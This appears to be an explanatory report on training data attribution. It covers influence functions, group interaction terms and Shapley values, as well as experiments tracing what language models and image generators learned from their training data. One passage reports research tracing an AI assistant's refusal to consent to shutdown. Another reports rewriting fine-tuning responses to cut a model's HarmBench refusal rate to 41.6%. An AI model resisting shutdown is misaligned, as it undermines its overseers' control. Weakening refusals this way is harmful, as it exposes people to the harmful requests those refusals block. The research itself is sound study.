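Each term in the last sum involves only one training example, so a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this follows from the first-order approximation, which assumes constant rates. The effects of real retraining don't have to add up. In the example with A, B and C, fading out either A or B alone changes nothing, so each scores 0. Their scores sum to 0, but the true effect of removing both is 1.

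The derivation also assumes that training reached a single lowest point. Zhu and Cangelosi explain that neural network training usually doesn't, and that $H$ may then have no usable inverse. In practice, researchers replace $H$ with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that always has an inverse. They must also avoid writing the matrix out, since it would have $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion parameters.

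For exact copies, a 2019 formula shows how far the plain sum can fall short. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, studied simple classifiers and derived a better approximation for the effect of removing $k$ identical copies of one training example:

$$\frac{k s}{1-k h}$$

Here $s$ is the influence score of one copy, and $h$ is roughly the share of the model's evidence on that point that comes from one copy. Suppose there are ten copies and $h$ is 0.09. Removing one copy has an effect of about $1.1s$. Removing all ten has an effect of $100s$, because very little other evidence is left, while the sum of the ten scores is only $10s$.

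### The interaction term

Heo and colleagues improve the estimate by dropping one of the two assumptions. They still assume that the parameters move at a constant rate, but they allow the target to curve:

$$\Delta f \approx \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top \Delta\theta + \frac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H_f\,\Delta\theta$$

$H_f$ is the Hessian of the target. Because $\Delta\theta$ is a sum over the group's members, the second part multiplies out into one term for every pair of members. Writing $u_i$ for $H^{-1}g_i$,

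$$\Delta f \approx \frac1n\sum_{i\in G}\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top u_i + \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j\in G} u_i^\top H_f\,u_j$$

The first sum is the ordinary influence score, and the second is the interaction term. If the target curves upwards, a pair's contribution is positive when both examples shift the model in similar directions and negative when they shift it in opposing directions.

A small example shows the correction at work. Suppose that a single number $d$ describes how far the parameters have moved, and that the loss on some output changes by $-d + d^2/2$. Adding a document to the training data moves $d$ by 0.3, and adding its duplicate moves it by another 0.3. The loss starts out falling at a rate of 1, so the first-order score of each document is $-0.30$ and the sum is $-0.60$. With both documents, $d$ is 0.6, and the true change is

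$$-0.6 + \frac{0.6^2}{2} = -0.42$$

The interaction term accounts for the missing 0.18. Half of this comes from the curve's effect on each document separately. Either document alone would change the loss by $-0.255$ rather than $-0.30$, a difference of 0.045 per document. The other 0.09 comes from adding both documents together.

Now suppose the model has already trained on both documents and the loss follows the same curve around its current parameters. Removing them moves $d$ by $-0.6$ and raises the loss by 0.78, while the plain sum is 0.60. So the plain sum overestimates the effect of adding similar documents and underestimates the effect of removing them.

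Heo and colleagues prove that in classification tasks, where the model learns to assign labels, the sign of the interaction between two similar examples depends on their labels. The examples are redundant if they have the same label and complementary if they have different ones. For instance, a model learns little more from two nearly identical pictures of a cat than from one, but pictures of a cat and a dog that look alike help it learn the boundary between the two labels.

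A term for each pair still can't represent every kind of redundancy. Let $r_i$ be 1 if someone removes source $i$ and 0 if not. The example with A, B and C is then

$$v = (1-r_C)(1-r_A r_B) = 1 - r_C - r_A r_B + r_A r_B r_C$$

The term $r_C$ is C's leave-one-out effect, and $r_A r_B$ is the redundancy between A and B. If any one of three sources is enough, however, the formula is $1 - r_1 r_2 r_3$, which has no terms for single sources or pairs. For the date of the lighthouse, the product has forty factors. Real models may lose a fact more gradually, with its probability falling a little as each document is removed. Single and pairwise terms can capture some of that loss, but they capture less the closer the loss is to all-or-nothing.

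### How well the estimates match retraining

Koh and colleagues expected the plain sum of the estimates for single examples to fail for groups, since removing one point of a cluster might change little while removing the whole cluster changed a lot. They trained logistic regression models, a simple kind of classifier, on five datasets. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, mostly by choosing examples that had something in common. The summed estimates were often much too small, but they ranked the groups well. Their rank correlation with the effects measured by retraining, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was between 0.89 and 0.99.

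This is not guaranteed. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial datasets in which the estimate and a more accurate approximation had opposite signs, or ranked groups quite differently. They left open why the estimate had worked so much better on real data, and whether it would also work well for neural networks.

They also applied the method to a language dataset written by paid crowdworkers, treating each worker's examples as a group. They estimated that removing all 35,000 examples from the most prolific worker would make the model perform worse, and retraining without those examples confirmed this. Across workers, the number of examples didn't predict influence.

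Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, tried to correct the estimate by letting the parameters change at a varying rate. The first term that the ordinary formula omits grows with the square of the fraction of data removed. This square is $10^{-8}$ for one example in 10,000 and 1/4 for half the dataset. When they removed half the training data from a logistic regression model of handwritten digits, their correction improved the estimate's correlation with the results of retraining by more than 55%. In a small neural network, neither the plain sum nor the corrected version correlated significantly with those results.

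Heo and colleagues put the curve in the target instead, partly because a neural network's parameters may not change smoothly as a group is gradually removed. They tested their estimate on six combinations of dataset and model: logistic regression and a small neural network on handwritten digits, the same kind of network on clothing pictures and on two sets of numerical data, and a larger image network on CIFAR-10. They chose groups on which earlier estimates were known to perform poorly. Each group consisted of one random example and the 399 others to which the model responded most similarly (99 others in one small dataset). They made 50 groups for each combination and retrained the model without each group in turn.

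The plain sum ranked the groups well for some models of handwritten digits, but its correlation with retraining was close to zero in the harder cases. Adding the interaction term gave the highest correlation in all six cases, improving it by up to 0.67. Also adding Basu and colleagues' correction either made little difference or made the result much worse. The interaction term also helped when Heo and colleagues used it to choose extra training data for a language model.

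These results are consistent with the high correlations that Koh and colleagues found. Their 2019 experiments used simple classifiers, which satisfy the derivation's assumptions, and groups of very different sizes. In one of Heo and colleagues' comparisons, all the groups were the same size and consisted of similar examples, so ranking them depended much more on the interactions that the plain sum leaves out.

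Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, identify another problem with adding scores. A total near zero may mean that every member of the group has almost no effect, or that some members have large effects in opposite directions that cancel out. In all three models the researchers tested, groups whose members' scores varied more tended to have larger errors.

They then split each group into two clusters and weighted each cluster's contribution separately, calculating the weights from a more accurate description of the loss's curvature. For a logistic regression model with 30% of its data removed, this raised the median $R^2$ from 0.891 with one weight per group to 0.945. For an image network with 1% removed, it rose from 0.965 to 0.975.

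Those figures are not comparable with the ones from retraining. Choi and colleagues checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the finished model would adjust to losing a group while being penalized for moving far from its old outputs and parameters. Earlier research had found that influence estimates for neural networks approximate this function better than they approximate retraining. The removed groups were also chosen at random, so they would rarely contain every copy of a fact.

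### Why nobody can test every group

A set of $n$ sources has $2^n$ subsets, and calculating the Shapley value exactly requires training a model on each. Lin and colleagues wanted to credit groups of pictures for the overall quality or variety of an image generator's output. Their smallest dataset had 20 groups, which form about a million subsets, while the other two had 50 celebrities (about $10^{15}$ subsets) and 258 artists (about $10^{77}$). They note that training a single diffusion model can take hundreds of days on one graphics processor. So they made a smaller version of the finished model, briefly fine-tuned it on a sample of the subsets and estimated the Shapley values from the results.

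A better exact method is unlikely to make Shapley values practical to compute in general. *Local Shapley* (2026) notes that computing the value for even one participant is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are individually easy to check. It proposes considering only the training examples relevant to the prediction. This can make the calculation much smaller, as long as the method for choosing examples doesn't miss any relevant ones.

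Restricting the search to groups of a certain size doesn't help much either, because a million documents form around $10^{192}$ groups of forty. If influence scores added up, nobody would need to search, because the most influential group of forty would be the forty documents with the highest scores. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that many methods use plain sums for this reason, but that doing so counts near-duplicates more than once.

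The top of such a ranking can therefore contain many copies of one fragment and none of another. Bai and Zhi found a version of this when they selected ten training examples from a dataset with ten classes. The ten examples with the highest Shapley values covered only 6.0 classes, while a method that chose each example for what it added to the previous choices covered 9.7.

It can be hard to find a group of sources by removing one document at a time and keeping it out only if the output gets worse. If any one of the forty documents is enough to produce the lighthouse date, the output stays the same until all forty are gone, so the earlier removals don't show which documents belong in the group.

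Another approach is to train models on a sample of subsets and use the results to learn a predictor, called a datamodel, that predicts $v$ for the rest. The simplest kind gives each source a fixed score and adds up the scores of the sources present. It can't describe even the example with A, B and C, where adding A or B alone to {C} raises $v$ from 0 to 1. Fixed scores that fit both changes would predict a value of 2 when all three are present.

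Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, use a more flexible formula. A full table for 24 sources has $2^{24}$ numbers, one for each subset. The paper shows that products of small factors can express this table with far fewer numbers when the structure consists of fragments with interchangeable sources, as in the lighthouse example. If A or B can supply X, and only C can supply Y, the formula is $(z_A + z_B - z_A z_B)\,z_C$, where each $z$ is 1 if that source is present.

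They tested this on small language-style models that had to carry out three arithmetic steps in a row. Groups of training data that taught the same step were redundant, while groups that taught different steps were complementary. With 24 groups, there are about 16.8 million possible training sets. After observing 1,024 of these, or about 0.006%, one version of their method had 89% less prediction error than the datamodel with fixed scores. It still required 1,024 separate training runs, and somebody had to divide the data into 24 groups first.

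Someone who already suspects a particular group of sources can test it by retraining one model without that group. A text search for the place name and the year should find most of the forty documents on the lighthouse's date, though it would probably miss the parish register behind the conclusion about the builders.

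## What do influence functions find when a language model learned from scattered text?

An influence function compares how the output and each training document would change the model's parameters. It doesn't rely on shared words, so in principle it could pick out the parish register. When researchers tried this on language models, much of the highest-scoring text did not state what the model had learned. Some of that text was noise, but the model turned out to need some of it.

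### Shortcuts for large models

The influence formula needs one gradient for the output and one for every training example, each with as many entries as the model has parameters. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) note in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that ranking all the training data for a single output takes about as much computation as training the model.

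Many methods save space by multiplying each gradient by a matrix of random numbers, which makes the gradient much shorter and keeps the angles between gradients roughly the same. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, shortened the gradients of a model with 8 billion parameters to 65,536 numbers each. The shortened gradients for the model's 365 million training passages still filled 87 terabytes.

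The Hessian needs a shortcut too. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compared three, all of which score a training example $z$ for an output $q$ as

$$\cos\left(\hat H^{-1/2}\,\hat g_q,\;\hat H^{-1/2}\,\hat g_z\right)$$

Here $\hat g_q$ and $\hat g_z$ are the shortened gradients, and $\hat H$ stands in for the Hessian. Including $\hat H$ gives less weight to directions in which many examples push the model, so that they don't drown out the directions specific to $q$.

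Gradient similarity leaves out this correction. TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, estimates $\hat H$ from how the entries of the shortened gradients vary together. This estimate ignores relationships between different blocks of the network and only loosely matches the true Hessian. TrackStar also gives less weight to whatever the test questions have in common, such as a shared template.

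K-FAC starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix, the usual replacement for the Hessian, but treats the network's layers as independent. It also assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs, which lets it replace one large matrix per layer with two small ones. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, this cuts 5.6 trillion entries to about 10 million. A variant called EK-FAC partly corrects for the second assumption.

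The cosine also loses information because it compares only the directions of the gradients. Its scores can rank training examples but can't estimate how much the output would change. Long, irrelevant documents tend to rank highest without the cosine because their gradients are large, but using it can let a three-word fragment outrank a whole page. All three methods still score one example at a time, so they can miss redundancy.

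### How widely influence spreads

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a network with more than about 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to apply them to language models with up to 52 billion. They didn't use the cosine, so the size of their scores is meaningful. A score of 1 predicts that one more copy of a training sequence would multiply the probability of the whole output by about 2.7.

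In the eight cases Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, no sequence scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1, which corresponds to an increase of about 11% in the output's probability. The outputs contained far more information than one such sequence could account for, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned to produce them from many sequences together.

The influence was spread unevenly, though. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all the positive influence, depending on the output. In a search of five million sequences, that 1% would still be 50,000 sequences.

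Larger models also drew on less literal similarities. In one test, the researchers traced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential sequences had only short strings of words in common with the refusal. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequences included two that a word-matching search would probably have missed: a scene from a novel in which astronauts part from their ship's computer, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

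The researchers were surprised to find that a sequence had much influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A guidebook entry that begins "In 1847" and then mentions Skerrow Point might therefore get almost no credit when someone asks for the lighthouse's date.

The researchers estimated these scores from only part of the training data. They checked the estimates against how a finished model would respond to a small adjustment, not against the results of retraining.

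### Facts, procedures and keyword search

Ruis and colleagues used the same approach to ask whether models draw on different kinds of text to answer factual questions and reasoning questions. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they chose 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematics problems. They ranked a sample of five million training documents for each question.

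The answer appeared in at least one of the 500 highest-ranked documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the mathematics problems, the figures were 7.4% and 0%, even though the researchers also counted answers whose steps appeared in separate documents. The sample did contain many of those steps. A keyword search of part of it found steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic problems in documents outside the top 500.

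The top documents more often showed how to solve the problem. For questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included code or formulas for calculating a slope in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, but influence scores for different factual questions were mostly uncorrelated.

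The evidence is mixed on whether facts come from a few documents and reasoning from many. Relative to the amount of information in the answer, individual documents had less influence on mathematics than on facts. Yet for the larger model, the top documents held a bigger share of the total positive influence for mathematics than for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times before it memorizes it. They also warn that the result could be noise, since the top document for the most concentrated mathematics problem was unrelated to it. The sample may also have missed rare documents that the models relied on for reasoning, but the researchers think this unlikely because many answers were in the sample and still scored low for influence.

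Chang and colleagues searched all of their 8-billion-parameter model's training data instead of a sample. They compared TrackStar on 5,415 facts with BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words. BM25 found a passage stating the fact among its first ten results 84.5% of the time, and TrackStar did so 51.5% of the time. On mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first relevant passage is always at the top and 0.5 if it is always second, BM25 scored 0.687 and TrackStar 0.338.

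The result reversed when the researchers measured how the passages affected the model. They gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. TrackStar's passages raised it by 2.11% on average and BM25's by 0.83%. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for sentences already labelled as stating the fact.

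This test somewhat favours TrackStar, because a training step follows the gradient and TrackStar ranks passages by their gradients. The test also measures what a passage would add to the trained model. A sentence that taught the model a fact early in training may have little left to add, and Chang and colleagues suspect that this lowers the scores of some very common facts.

Many of TrackStar's other top passages were partial matches. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. The model also correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. Some passages were plainly irrelevant, such as an advertisement for a comedy podcast that ranked first for a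 question about the city where Cadillac was founded.

### Removing a property and looking for it

Neither study removed a fact from the training data to see whether the model still learned it. Sindlinger and colleagues did this in November 2026, with both facts and grammar. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, trained a second model on the rest, and compared it with a model trained on everything. Where only the full model answered correctly, they tested whether influence scores would identify the removed sentences.

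Their models had the same design as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For grammar, the researchers chose four patterns and tested each with pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible:

- "There are few cars", but not "There are all cars".
- "Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?"
- "I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore".
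- "The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself".

A model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. For facts, it had to choose the right answer from a list of 5 to 60 under each of three wordings of the question. The researchers considered only facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together at least ten times in the training text.

They ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the right answer than a wrong one. The last column below gives the largest share of removed-type sentences that any of the three methods placed in its top ten:

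| Property | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy after removal | Best precision in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| "Not … anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| "Himself" or "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

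For facts, the relevant sentences were mixed in with five million others, so even 26% is far better than chance. K-FAC did best on all four grammar patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity was the weakest throughout.

The precision of influence functions did not track how much the model depended on the sentences. When trained without words like "himself" and "herself", the model could only guess which one was right, yet at most 30% of the sentences that influence functions ranked highest contained such words. BM25 scored 100% here because the two sentences in each pair differ only in that word.

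The ranking also needs a wrong answer to compare with the right one, and someone tracing an ordinary output may not have a suitable wrong answer. Ranking by the right answer alone gave similar results for facts and two of the grammar patterns, but it didn't work well enough for "not … anymore" and "himself".

### Why facts survived the removal

Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only 3.7 points for the mixed text and 3.2 for Wikipedia. These drops are net of the facts that only the filtered model got right. On Wikipedia, the full model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts right, and the filtered model got 261 of those wrong. But the filtered model's total was only about 100 lower, so it must have gotten nearly 160 facts right that the full model had missed.

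Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the lists of possible answers. If the training data no longer mention Warsaw, for example, a model is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic and may correctly choose Prague. Chance may also have contributed, since the researchers trained each model only once and shuffled the two training sets differently.

Even so, the filtered model still got about 400 of the 660 facts right. The filter probably missed some supporting sentences because they used a name it didn't recognize. The researchers also kept sentences that named only one of the two entities if that entity was very common, such as France, because removing them all would have changed the text collection as a whole. Prior research cited in the paper found that a model can learn from these sentences which answers are likely in general, and that it can guess from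 related facts.

The top-ranked sentences fit this explanation. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia models, 66% of the sentences in the top ten named only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% named both. Others named neither entity but contained the relation, such as "capital of".

Sindlinger and colleagues concede that their method works only for properties that a model learns from particular sentences. If the model instead learns a property by combining examples, no set of sentences can fully isolate it. They chose patterns that seemed to depend on specific examples, yet found that interactions between examples still mattered considerably. Their method is therefore poorly suited to inferred content such as the lighthouse conclusion or the hidden cities, because there would be no particular sentences to remove.

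### Error or diffuse learning?

A high score for a sentence that doesn't contain the property could be a mistake, or correct if the model learned from indirect evidence. Removing such sentences can help distinguish the two, because if their scores are mistakes, removing them should do no more harm than removing random sentences.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 15 grammatical patterns. They trained five small models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and ranked the sentences by influence on each pattern. They then set aside every sentence that contained the pattern and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data.

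One pattern was the choice between "themselves" and "herself" in sentences such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". The pronoun must agree with "adults", although "Victoria" is closer. A high-scoring indirect example was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the same kind of agreement but no clause between the noun and the pronoun.

For every pattern in every model, removing the indirect sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The researchers measured accuracy on test sentences they had not used for the ranking. The removed sentences were also fairly specific to their pattern. Removing one pattern's indirect sentences lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on other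 patterns by 0.3.

For 14 of the 15 patterns, sentences containing the pattern made up less than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and for the other they made up 34.1%. A check that counted only these sentences as correct would have marked most of the rankings as failures. Many of the sentences in Sindlinger and colleagues' grammar rankings were also partly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "The boy hurt himself".

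For grammar, high scores for indirect evidence are often accurate for the group, but not necessarily for each sentence, since a group of 60,000 could contain many that have no effect. Dai and colleagues also didn't check by hand how many direct examples their filters had missed. The largest drops were generally in patterns the models had barely learned.

The evidence for facts is weaker. Sindlinger and colleagues removed many sentences that named one entity along with those that named both, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. Using an extra training step, Chang and colleagues showed that a passage can make an answer more probable without stating the fact. But a passage that mentions Paris often might make "Paris" a more probable answer to any question about a city, and so influence the output without being where the model learned that particular fact.

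Some of the high scores look like errors. In the Wikipedia rankings, 22% of the top sentences had no finite verb, and most of these mentioned one of the right entities. An example is "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these high scores to the cosine, which gives a single name great weight in a very short text.

### How far the methods agree

If different methods picked out the same documents, that would be some reason to trust them. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned language models. Some methods used gradients, some used the model's internal states, and the rest measured similarity between texts, by shared words or with a separate model that converts texts into lists of numbers. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately on how to rank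 the training data. Agreement between different kinds was low, and it varied by task but little by model.

Earlier research often found that quite different methods performed about equally well in practice. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that this is because the methods can agree on which of two documents matters more without agreeing on how to rank the whole training set. Such agreement would be of little help to someone who wants to name the top ten sources of an output.

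Even a single formula can give different rankings depending on how researchers apply it. Sindlinger and colleagues tried three ways of applying K-FAC and EK-FAC to the same sentences. Two gave nearly the same rankings, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.97. The third, which compresses the output gradient differently, gave rankings that had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the others. This was a small check, with 16 test pairs for each grammar pattern.

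Some of the error comes from what trajectory-based methods assume about training. These methods estimate an example's influence by following its effect through the later steps of training. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that they assume a simple training procedure called SGD, whereas most modern models use AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter and carries over information from earlier steps.

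They derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with the true effect of leaving an example out of one training step. For GPT-2, the rank correlation rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. For the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, it rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67. The comparison measured the effects of single examples, not of groups.

### Deleting and rewriting the top examples

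A developer might care less about rankings than about whether changing the top-ranked examples changes the model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed approximation errors and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. More fundamentally, they argued that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour. Ruis and colleagues got better results with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy fell more when they removed high-influence documents than when they removed random ones.

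Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, fine-tuned four open models to follow instructions and studied how often the models declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence on this behaviour, selected the top and bottom 2.5%, and tested several kinds of change on them. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to what the influence scores predicted.

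The researchers then kept the instructions in the selected examples and rewrote the responses. Rewriting them as refusals made the models refuse more often, and rewriting them as answers made the models refuse less often. Both effects were much larger than those of rewriting random examples.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using a 7-billion-parameter model. The unmodified model scored 84.1% on HarmBench, which tests such refusals. The score fell to 82.5% after deleting the examples that supposedly did most to encourage refusal, and to 80.6% after deleting random examples. Rewriting the responses in the opposite direction lowered it to 41.6% for the selected examples and 63.1% for random ones.

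Dai and colleagues also removed about 2.5% of their data, and their models did get worse. But they trained from scratch, so their models could learn the pattern only from the remaining sentences. The models that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned had already learned from a huge amount of other text, and they still had the other 97.5% of the fine-tuning examples. That redundancy may explain why deletion had so little effect. Rewriting differs from deletion because it gives the model a competing answer to learn, for example if someone changes the date in three of the forty lighthouse documents from 1847 to 1874.

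For the same reason, the success of rewriting doesn't prove that the original examples produced the behaviour. The model learns something new from the rewritten responses, and Luo and colleagues used the influence scores only to decide where to put those responses.

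## Does the link to any one image or artist fade as training data grows?

If redundancy explains why deleting training examples often does so little, deleting any one source should matter less as the training set grows, because a larger set has more material that can take its place. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, found this decline in image generators and named it attribution decay. Their experiment measured only what happens when one image, one person or one artist is missing from the training data, so it does not support the claim in some news reports that nobody can trace AI images at all.

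### Removing a source without retraining

Dai and Gifford avoided training a new model for every source by building a generator out of several diffusion models, which they call a diffusion ensemble. They trained each model separately on its own subset of the data. At each step of generation, every model predicts the noise in the image, and the ensemble uses the average. To see what the ensemble would have produced without a source, they switch off every model trained on it and generate the image again from the same noise.

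This works only if switching off those members doesn't also remove other sources. Dai and Gifford therefore give each unit (an image, or all images of one person or by one artist) a code word, a string of 0s and 1s with one digit for each member. A 1 means that the member trains on that unit. All code words have the same number of 1s, and no two units share one. With four members and two 1s per code word, there are six possibilities:

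| Unit | Code word | Members that train on it | Members left after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| B | 1010 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| C | 1001 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| D | 0110 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
| E | 0101 | 2 and 4 | 1 and 3 |
| F | 0011 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 |

To remove A, the researchers switch off members 1 and 2. Member 3 was trained on B, D and F, and member 4 on C, E and F, so the remaining pair was trained on everything except A.

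The same is true for any number of members. Another unit could disappear along with A only if all its members were also members of A. Since both units are the same size, they would then have exactly the same members and share a code word.

With $n$ members, the largest number of code words comes from making half the digits 1s:

$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}$$

The number of units an ensemble can cover roughly doubles with each extra member, so the number of members needed grows only logarithmically with the number of units. Six members are enough for 20 units, 19 for 50,000, and 33 for a billion. Most of the ensembles in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier preprint on the same research, had 22 members, enough for 705,432 units.

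The method saves training time, but the researchers still have to generate a new picture for every removal. In the preprint, generating them all took a few minutes for 256 units and a few days for 50,000.

On a standard measure of image quality, the ensembles performed about as well as single diffusion models trained on the same data, so poor image quality doesn't rule them out as a stand-in for ordinary generators. They did relatively worse with little data, when their pictures tended to be blurry, and relatively better with more.

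### How much the picture changes

Let $y$ be a generated picture and $y_{-i}$ the picture that the ensemble produces from the same noise without unit $i$. Dai and Gifford define the counterfactual radius as the largest change that any single removal causes:

$$\mathrm{CR}(y)=\max_i\; d(y,\,y_{-i})$$

They measured the distance $d$ in two main ways. One compares the pictures pixel by pixel. The other uses OpenCLIP, a model that converts each picture into a list of numbers reflecting its content.

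The experiment used 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public datasets, including handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs, celebrity faces and art. Each ensemble generated between 25 and 100 pictures, whose radii were averaged. The average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law, which is a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.85 for pixel distance and 0.59 for OpenCLIP distance, so training-set size predicts changes in pixels much better than changes in content. The decline is more striking because a larger training set usually also means more removals, and so more chances of a large change.

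Each unit was a single image in 16 of the ensembles, all images of one person in six trained on faces, and all images by one artist in two trained on art. In all three cases, the radii were significantly smaller for the largest training set than for the smallest.

The evidence is weakest for artists because it comes from only two collections, which differ in content as well as size. The small one has 1,336 artworks by 744 artists, or fewer than two each on average. The large one has 50,000 artworks and, according to the preprint, 2,108 artists, or about 24 works each. The small collection contains only faces, while the large one also contains landscapes and other subjects, so some of the difference in radius could come from the subject matter.

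Pictures generated from the same collection can also differ in how much they depend on one artist. The grid of nearly identical portraits that many news outlets reproduced came from a model trained on the work of 744 artists, which matches the small collection. Removing any one artist's work barely changed the portrait. But another picture, from a model trained on 1,336 artworks, changed significantly when the researchers removed everything by the 15th-century painter Robert Campin.

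A radius of exactly zero is practically impossible when pixel values can vary continuously, so Dai and Gifford trained another ensemble on handwritten digits in pure black and white. Of the 3,731 digits it generated, 14 stayed the same in every pixel whichever unit the researchers removed.

According to the preprint, the researchers divided 59,984 training images at random into 190 groups. Each removal took out about 316 images, which made the test harder. But each of the 20 members had trained on only about a tenth of the data, so removing a group switched off about two members and left the other 18 unchanged. This made an identical result more likely.

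### When the closest match is the wrong answer

People who suspect that a generator drew on a particular picture often rely on resemblance. Dai and Gifford tested this method by finding the training picture closest to each output, removing the unit that contained it, and generating the output again. If the new output was still closest to the removed unit, they counted the original attribution as false, since the ensemble could produce the resemblance without that unit.

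The closest match can also change for unrelated reasons, so they repeated the test with a randomly chosen unit. They define the false attribution rate as

$$\mathrm{FAR}=\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

where $p_1$ is the share of cases in which the match stays the same after removing the matching unit, and $p_2$ is the share in which it stays the same after removing a random one. For example, if these are 60% and 80%, the false attribution rate is 75%. The formula assumes that unrelated changes are about equally common whether the original attribution was right or wrong.

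The rate was higher for ensembles trained on more data. In two further series of ensembles, one trained on digits and the other on clothing, the rate rose almost steadily with the number of training images, though at different speeds. In one example, from an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match to the output was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the output largely unchanged.

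The preprint describes the opposite test, which started from the unit whose removal changed the output most. That unit usually looked similar to the output when the training set was small, but the resemblance was weaker in larger sets.

An attribution is false in this sense if the closest picture was not necessary for the output. The picture could still have contributed, like each of the forty documents that give the lighthouse date.

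Some researchers still think that resemblance is evidence of influence. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* presents a method that scores training images by comparing them with an output. It doesn't use the model, so the scores are the same for every model trained on those images. The paper argues that people can often tell which images probably inspired a picture without knowing how the generator works. That is a reasonable account of what viewers notice, but scores that ignore the model can't establish what a particular model would have produced without a given training image.

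### Ruling out other explanations

Several features of the experiment could have produced the decline by themselves. Dai and Gifford tested the main ones:

| Possible explanation | Test | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| The effect comes from the ensemble design | Train ordinary models from scratch, leaving out one image each time | 256 and 1,024 |
| In a larger set, each removal takes out a smaller share of the data | Divide the data into 96 groups and remove one group at a time | 256 to 8,192 |
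| Models with small training sets see each image more often | Give every ensemble the same number of passes through its data | 10,627 and 162,770 |
| Generators that follow instructions behave differently | Use text prompts | 712 to 162,770 |

The radius was significantly smaller for the larger training set in every test, and when the models generated digits to match a label. Dai and Gifford report that the decline also held for two other measures of image similarity, LPIPS and DINOv2. The preprint's results were less consistent and showed no statistically significant trend for DINOv2.

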